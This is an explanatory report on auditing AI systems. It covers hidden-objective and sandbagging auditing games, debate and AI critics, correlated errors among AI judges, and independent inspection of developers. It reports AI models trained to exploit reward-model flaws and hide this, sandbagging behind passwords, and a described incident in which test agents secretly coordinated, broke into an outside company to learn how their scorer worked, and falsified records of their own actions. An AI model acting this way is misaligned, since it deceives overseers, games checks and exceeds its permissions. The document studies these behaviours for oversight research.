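In an *auditing game*, one group gives a model a hidden property and another group tries to find out what it is. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that predict human ratings during training, and to conceal that it was doing so.

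*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The model first learned from invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or write numbers with unnecessary decimal places. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of these flaws. The researchers left the rest out of this stage to test whether the model would exploit them too, which would show that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

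Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

The successful teams looked at which features of a sparse autoencoder were active, searched the training data, and prompted the model in unusual ways. One such prompt, which has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples. Another, which has the model continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, did so in 11.4%. These prompts sometimes got around the training against confessions because that training had covered ordinary conversations.

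The result suggests that white-box access can determine whether a team finds a hidden objective. But only one team had black-box access, so chance or skill could also explain its failure. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. The training data was unusually helpful because it contained documents that described the flaws, and the researchers had also trained the sparse autoencoder on those documents. If an objective arose by accident, the training data would probably not contain such documents.

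### The replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model also learned to exploit the flaws they had held back. After training against confessions, it almost never revealed its objective, even to an automated questioner that already had this information.

The two unusual prompts that had worked in the original game also produced almost no revelations in 100 samples each. The first had originally succeeded 1.2% of the time. At that rate, it had about a 30% chance of producing nothing in 100 samples, so its failure may not mean much. The second had originally succeeded 11.4% of the time and at that rate would almost certainly have produced something, so its failure shows a real difference between the models.

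A sparse autoencoder was more promising, although it had not been trained on the invented documents. One feature became active whenever the model exploited a flaw and when it read the documents about those flaws. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers already knew the objective when they found the feature, and are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not know the objective.

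### When black-box tools do better

The largest comparison so far favours black-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The auditor was an AI agent that could always hold ordinary conversations with the model and usually had one extra tool. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

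| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with many varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages, with many varied prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's answer for it, with many varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Alter activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

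The three best tools relied on a second AI model to write the varied prompts. When the auditor had to write them itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. These techniques also require more control than an ordinary chat window provides, so "black-box" access can mean quite different levels of control.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points in the models with the strongest training against confessions. Altering activations to increase honesty, for example, often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. In other cases the tool provided a useful clue that the auditor did not know how to use. A sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming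 tests, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

These results also depend on the auditor, an inexpensive model called Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable auditor might use the clues better.

### False alarms and a game the auditors lost

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark could not measure how often an auditor wrongly reports one in a model that has none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes such a test, in which an auditor examined an ordinary Llama model with no planted goal. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of cases that the model had no hidden goal. It usually described a vague goal of maximising user engagement. With two other sets of instructions, the auditor was right about half the time.

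False alarms also contributed to a defeat for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied *sandbagging* in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, which could make a dangerous model look safe enough to release. One team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To confuse the auditors, the team gave the other three harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives.

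In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones, so they classified only one of the five models correctly. The sandbagging models were hard to recognise because their trainers had taught them to imitate a weaker model's answers. The probes gave correct warnings about one sandbagging model, but the double negatives also triggered warnings, and the auditors did not know which ones to trust.

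In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance, and the auditors identified the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by labeling all five as sandbagging.

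Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it. A developer that wants to know the most a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, as long as training brings out its full ability. But Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. The auditors may also have failed for other reasons, since there was only one team of them and the trainers had set out to deceive them.

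False alarms matter more when hidden objectives are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and an instrument flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It will flag 9 models with a hidden objective and 99 without. Only about one flag in twelve will be correct, so an examiner needs a second, independent test before acting on a flag.

### Planted and natural properties

Researchers can check whether an instrument works only if they already know the right answer. They therefore test it on *model organisms*, models in which somebody has planted a property, much as the law firm tests its lawyers with planted errors. An instrument that passes may still fail on properties that arose naturally.

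One problem is that results depend on how the property was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of interpretability tools still varied greatly with the training method. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a property would arise naturally.

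Planting a property can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a good model organism should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities and otherwise produce natural outputs and activations. The 80 published model organisms they examined retained, on average, 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation quality, but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. In a second collection, one tool recovered the planted behaviour more easily from models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

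A tool can look better than it is if narrow training leaves obvious traces in the model, or worse if the model is damaged.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI model read a conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would greatly alter the behaviour, as renaming the inputs had done for Gemma. Sometimes it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three had helped auditors find planted properties, but none improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictor models from three companies.

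This seems to be because a planted quirk often shows up as something out of place. If a model has a secret word, its activations may contain that word when nothing in the conversation mentions it. Gemma's error, by contrast, came from names that were already in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated a cause and its effect only 0.6% of the time.

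This test has its own limits. Changing the prompt could reveal the cause of every behaviour, so an examiner could simply have done that. The predictor also could not alter activations, though doing so might have exposed the connection. The tools may do better on problems that changing the prompt cannot solve, but their answers are hardest to check on those problems.

New testing methods often appear before anyone knows their error rates. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes to reveal hidden behaviours by observing how a model learns from examples of them. It reports no rates for misses or false alarms. The method also requires the examiner to already have examples of the suspected behaviour.

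### How reliable could interpretability become?

The case for interpretability is that a deceptive AI could tell people whatever they wanted to hear, but would probably find it much harder to fake the internal processing behind its answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has urged more work on interpretability as a way to develop reliable safeguards.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who once held this view, now doubts that the field will achieve high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people. As a rough standard for high reliability, he suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Current tools miss some of what happens in a model, and researchers have no complete account of a model's workings to check them against. Models seem to contain many small, messy rules of thumb as well as clear structures. An examiner may find evidence of deception,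 but if she finds none, she can't tell whether there was none to find or she missed it. A capable system might even learn to process information in ways the tools can't read.

The sample size needed to validate an instrument supports his doubt. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 99.9% of hidden objectives, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 models with planted objectives and find the objective every time. Those models would also have to resemble ones in which such objectives arise naturally. AuditBench has 56 models, and its best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs.

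Nanda is no more optimistic about black-box methods, and he recommends that researchers keep interpretability and combine it with other imperfect methods. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every answer, and it can trigger a more intensive check. Researchers can also use interpretability to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, which they then test by other means. This last benefit is uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and in each one an AI model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

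A second instrument adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. Researchers can measure how much the failures overlap on models with planted objectives, but they do not yet know whether the overlap would be the same for objectives that nobody planted.

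## Can another AI serve as the independent tool?

People cannot read everything AI systems produce, so many organisations have a second AI system read it first. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools came to review about 84% of code changes. How much such a review adds depends on whether the second system makes the same mistakes as the first and whether a person can confirm what it reports.

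The argument for AI reviewers is that finding a flaw takes much more effort than confirming one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike gives the example of a bug in a large program. If someone tells a programmer which line is wrong and which input makes it fail, she can try that input herself. A lawyer who hears that the fourth citation in a memo is invented only has to look it up. Leike concedes that there are exceptions, such as signatures, since it is easier to write your own than to tell whether a given scribble is yours.

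This argument covers only the flaws that the assistant reports. If the assistant reports none, the person has nothing to confirm. The memo may be sound, or the assistant may have missed a flaw.

### Critics

The simplest assistant is a *critic*, a model that lists the flaws in another model's output. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics to comment on code written by language models (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, although most of those tasks did not involve code.

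However, the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, not by finding bugs the critic had missed.

OpenAI trained the critics on human feedback, which favors output that people approve of, as it does in any other model trained this way. A convincing criticism can still be wrong, so the 63% preference is weaker evidence than the number of real bugs caught.

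### Debate before a human judge

An AI critic working alone may leave out a flaw, and nobody contradicts it. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. This imitates the situation of a reviewer who hears only the system's own case.

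In two of the main studies with human judges, the judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while the debaters could read and quote it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested human and AI debaters, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested AI debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19.

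Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and asked them about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific question in three short turns each.

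| Study | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| The same study, AI debaters | 78% | 80% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | 88% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, before and after | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

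Debate did better in every row except the second. The AI debaters of 2023 were poor at finding evidence, and 35% of the material they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

The judges in the last row gained 16 points, but they began below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups of that size, the final score of 57.6% could be due to chance, and so could the nine-point gap between the two final scores. The improvement from before to after the debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028).

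All of these comparisons also give debate an advantage, because its judges hear both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a fairer baseline, *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser replies to the other. Only a comparison with that baseline would show whether rebuttal helps. The studies also don't show that debate is better than giving judges the evidence itself, which was the most useful form of help in Jain's experiments.

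Debate seems to work best when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier experiments where the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Two copies of one model also have the same gaps in their knowledge. For example, if the model doesn't know that a higher court has overruled a decision, neither copy will mention it.

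Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI did not work reliably. In the same experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. But the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. None of the three small models improved significantly.

### Assistants that explain another model

Some researchers now want to train AI assistants specifically for oversight. General-purpose chatbots will be superhuman at oversight only once AI systems are superhuman in general, which would be too late. A specialised assistant could reach that level earlier if developers trained it on enough examples of the task.

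Such training needs a way to score the assistant's answers automatically. Many oversight tasks allow this because their answers are hard to find but easy to test. For example, one assistant searches for prompts that make a model give harmful advice, and another program can run each prompt it finds and judge the reply. Another assistant describes what makes a *neuron*, a small unit inside a model, become active. A program scores each description by using it to predict when the neuron will be active and comparing the prediction with the neuron's actual activity. One such specialised assistant, built on a small Llama model, outperformed the much larger GPT-4.

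If small models can do this work, universities and other outsiders could build them without developing frontier AI. The checker's builders would then also have interests independent of the frontier developers'.

The argument is weaker where nobody can easily test the answer. An assistant might flag a model for possibly doing poor safety research on purpose, but experts might be unable to tell whether the assistant is right. The automatic score can also be wrong. In the neuron example, a language model turns the description into predictions, so training may favour descriptions that suit that model over ones that people understand.

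Like any monitor, the assistant becomes less reliable if a developer trains a model against it. Using it only for audits reduces this risk, but then it cannot help correct the model during training.

A better test of an assistant that explains a model is whether people who have used it can correctly answer questions about the model that they could not answer before. The test requires questions with known answers, and those answers still have to come from a source other than the assistant.

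### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

A firm might have a model from a different company check its memos, hoping that the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing among wrong answers |
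|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly reported a connection between them.

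If an AI judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts this expected agreement. Let *c* be how often two models choose the same option, and *e* how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would do so:

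- similarity: (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of the questions (64% where both are right and 1% where both happen to choose the same wrong option). If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than unrelated models would show. The full measure also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options.

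Nine AI judges graded written answers from other models without seeing the right answers. They gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and grade. Much of this was because better models deserved higher grades, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after accounting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

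Both teams found that similarity grows with capability. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of about the same accuracy from other developers, and the more accurate ones had more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Faulty answer keys are another possible explanation. As models improve, these account for a larger share of their apparent errors, and good models will agree with each other on those questions. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so they do not show how often current models miss the same flaw in a long memo.

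Later work with newer models points the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, their votes are worth as much as this number of independent votes:

- effective votes: *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

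The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. The panel as a whole scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

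Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that a narrow majority rejected. Errors in forecasts are easier to identify, because the event either happens or doesn't. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters in earlier research.

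### Whether AI checkers defer to their tools

An AI checker that consults other tools could copy their mistakes, as people do. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with language models that look for security holes in code. The models received notes from a static analyser, a conventional program that examines code without running it. The notes listed risky operations and which safeguards were present or missing.

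The researchers used pairs of functions from real software, one with a security hole and one in which programmers had fixed it. They then falsified some of the notes, either by claiming that the faulty version had the safeguard it lacked (a *false assurance*) or by claiming that the fixed version lacked a safeguard it had (a *false alarm*). Anyone who read the code could see that these notes were wrong.

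One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the faulty functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They helped deepseek-chat clear more of the repaired functions (79% instead of 67%), because it looked for the supposedly missing safeguard and found it.

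The model deepseek-chat could usually recognise a false assurance but often did not check. During ordinary audits, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Part of the difference may remain, because establishing that a safeguard is absent is harder than finding one that is there.

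People make a similar mistake when they stop looking because an automated aid has reported no problem. The similarity is only partial, since people also follow false alarms, as the pilots in Mosier's study did when they shut down a working engine.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on one set of functions, but the gain on a new set was small and not significant. Detection rose from 54% to 66% on new functions when the model verified the notes in a separate step and was then shown which claims the code contradicted. The same procedure helped a second model less, and that gain could be due to chance.

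*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), a smaller study, tested whether models give up correct answers. Four Claude models were shown 20 medical images, each with a yes-or-no question. After each answer, the model received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

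| Model | False finding from the tool | False finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The newer models resisted wrong advice from the tool but not from the radiologist. But in the experiment Sánchez describes, wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert.

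The table may exaggerate the influence of the radiologist's name. The models received the radiologist's sentence automatically but saw the tool's finding only if they used the tool, which Sonnet 5 did in 8 of its 15 cases. The models may also have trusted the sentence because it arrived like a message from the user. The experiment stopped at 20 of the planned 251 cases, so the exact rates mean little.

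Deferring to a radiologist, who is probably better at reading images, can also be sensible, but a model that defers does not provide a second opinion. Opus 5 first described a normal, dome-shaped diaphragm, but after being given the false finding, it reported that the dome was gone. When the models abandoned a right answer, they almost never mentioned any conflict with the finding they had received. A supervisor who read only the final explanation would think that the model had confirmed the radiologist's finding from the image.

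### Who checks the checker

If a firm needs an AI to check its memos because its lawyers cannot, it may also need something to check that AI, then something to check the second checker, and so on. Leike describes tasks arranged in levels. People can judge the first level unaided, the second with an assistant trained on the first, and the third with an assistant trained on the second. But people soon lose the ability to judge the assistant's work directly. An assistant might also learn which tasks people can check and do careful work only on those.

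Adding more checkers of the same kind does not solve this. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses chains in which every checker must approve an output. In a simplified version of its argument, 20% of outputs are wrong and all correct outputs pass. The checkers share a blind spot, so they all accept the same tenth of the wrong outputs. Each checker independently accepts 30% of the other wrong outputs.

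| Checkers in the chain | Approved work that is wrong | The same, if the checkers' misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.001% |

The first few checkers reduce errors, but no number of them can bring the error rate below 2.4%. The wrong outputs that remain are in the blind spot. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that such errors also survive when a system revises its work in response to the checker's objections, because the checker never objects to them.

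Using checkers from different model families can shrink the blind spot. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, groups of seven AI judges discussed a debate before giving a verdict. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in groups that mixed models, but not in groups of identical ones. Still, Kohli's nine judges came from seven families and were worth only about two independent votes. Using a different type of AI judge may not be enough either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of specialised grading models were correlated with those of general language models.

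Conventional software can end the regress for some questions. A program that looks up citations in the court's database gives the same result each time, and a lawyer can repeat the search. It can still have bugs, and it checks only what its programmers wrote it to check. The firm should also read the program's result directly, because if an AI summarises it, someone has to check the summary. Liu and Gao's experiment shows that an AI may pass on a tool's false assurance without examining it.

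Planting errors lets researchers measure how well a checker works without following its reasoning. Leike proposes a randomised trial in which people look for flaws in a mix of original answers and subtly flawed copies, some working alone and others with the AI assistant. If people with the assistant find more of the flaws, the assistant is useful. He describes an earlier experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques, though he calls the effect subtle. As in auditing games, success with planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that nobody planted. If an AI writes the flaws, an assistant based on a similar model might detect that AI's style instead of the flaws.

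Finally, a firm can require the critic to give evidence that a person can verify. If the critic reports an invented decision, it should give the citation, and if it reports a bug, it should give an input that makes the program fail. The lawyer can then look up the citation in a database, and the programmer can run the program on that input, so neither has to rely on the critic's word. This protects them from false alarms but not from flaws the critic misses.

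### What people still have to do

Suppose a critic reads 1,000 memos, 50 of which contain a serious error, and flags 40 of the faulty memos and 40 sound ones. If each flag includes a specific objection that a lawyer can verify in five minutes, she can check all 80 in under seven hours, which is too little time to read 1,000 memos carefully.

But ten faulty memos remain among the 920 that the critic passed. Even if she caught every error in the memos she inspected, she would have to inspect about 240 of the 920 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. This is slow, but only such random checks can show what the critic misses. If she finds an error, she should find out why the critic missed it, since the same blind spot may affect many other memos.

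Leike hopes that machines will eventually do all the intellectual work of evaluation, so people can concentrate on saying what they want. Even that is difficult when the task is complex. For example, a client may want a memo that is cautious about the law but still recommends a course of action, and her lawyer has to decide how much caution is too much. An AI critic can point out that the memo ignores a risk, but the lawyer has to decide whether the client should take that risk.

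## Who should inspect AI developers, and on what terms?

A law firm that drafts memos with an AI system can test the system from outside and have a second AI check the memos. But it can't see the developer's training records, unreleased models or logs of an incident inside the company. Someone with access has to inspect these, and the developer usually decides who gets access.

A developer's own staff are the best-informed inspectors, and they may be completely honest and use sound methods. But their interests aren't independent of the developer, which sets their pay, can stop their work and decides whether anyone outside reads their findings. An outside firm that the developer chooses and pays may also have good information and sound methods, but it has a similar problem because it wants the developer to hire it again.

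Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating profits. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen's accountants had the skill to question Enron's accounts, but objecting could have cost the firm both sources of income. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors of public companies from selling those clients certain other services.

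That rule still lets the client pick the auditor, which is another problem. Suppose three honest inspectors each have a 20% chance of passing an unsafe system, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the developer can ask all three and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one passes the system is 49% (1 − 0.8³). Banks had a similar choice before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid agencies to rate the securities they sold. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency went to another.

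### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors took none.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants, they randomly chose 233 for the new rules, while the others continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules made three changes:

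- *Assignment*: the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- *Pay*: auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of money from the plant.
- *Back-checks*: outside technical experts repeated the measurements after a random 20% of the auditors' visits.

In the second year, auditors under the new rules also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Auditors working under the new rules reported much more accurately and falsely cleared fewer plants. The plants they audited also polluted less, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audit.

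The back-checks made repeated cheating risky. An auditor who falsified one visit had a 20% chance of a repeat measurement, but one who falsified ten had an 89% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

A second part of the trial raised the number of government inspections from about two to about four per plant each year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this was because several steps still remained before any penalty. More inspection may therefore achieve little if nobody acts on the findings.

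The Gujarat rules are harder to copy for AI developers because an AI inspector's findings are harder to check. A technician can check a factory auditor's work by returning to the chimney and taking the same reading again, but nobody has a comparable reading for how likely a model is to deceive its users. A regulator could still assign and pay AI inspectors as in Gujarat, but it would find it much harder to pay them for accuracy.

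### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened and the terms of the inspection.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but the agents discovered that they shared a store of software packages and began leaving messages in it.

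The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed, wrongly, that the scoring program would read the transcripts of their work and disqualify them. So they looked for ways to deceive the program, and attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the program worked. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

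The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit organisation that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

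According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they seemed to be looking for clues about the scorer more than for the answers. This is worse for oversight because it means the agents were trying to defeat the check itself. METR also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions, for example by making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases it found were small tests of the technique. OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on METR's work, so it is unclear how much of this would have become public without the visitors.

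METR could not check several important things:

- OpenAI set the dates under examination, June 26 to July 13. Earlier unauthorised message boards, in use since May, were outside the scope, and so was the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent another incident.
- An unreleased model ran about 95% of the agents. METR could not put questions to it, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
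- METR could request records but could not search OpenAI's systems for them.

The last restriction affected the evidence. On the first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set for the third visit. METR then took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcripts they came from. It estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Without this check, METR would have had to take OpenAI's word that the set was nearly complete.

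The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The same model was behind about 5% of the attackers. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed. Inspectors are less independent when they have to use a developer's model to examine that developer's model.

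OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR's need for OpenAI's goodwill is more troubling for its independence, even though neither organisation paid the other. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits it was aware that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

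### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to *embed* outside evaluators, which means giving them access similar to an employee's. Embedded evaluators could observe a model's training and question staff about decisions, instead of testing the finished model for a few days.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. The conflict of interest resembles Andersen's, because Accenture could lose other business if it displeased Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

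Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which creates a conflict of interest. To its credit, Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), but this does not remove the conflict.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. METR's earlier work for Anthropic was narrower. For example, METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's own risk report, on the dangers of automated AI research. A reviewer can find weak arguments in such a report, but an embedded evaluator is more likely to discover what it omits.

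OpenAI was slower to name its evaluators. On October 9 it said that it was finalising contracts and would announce details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

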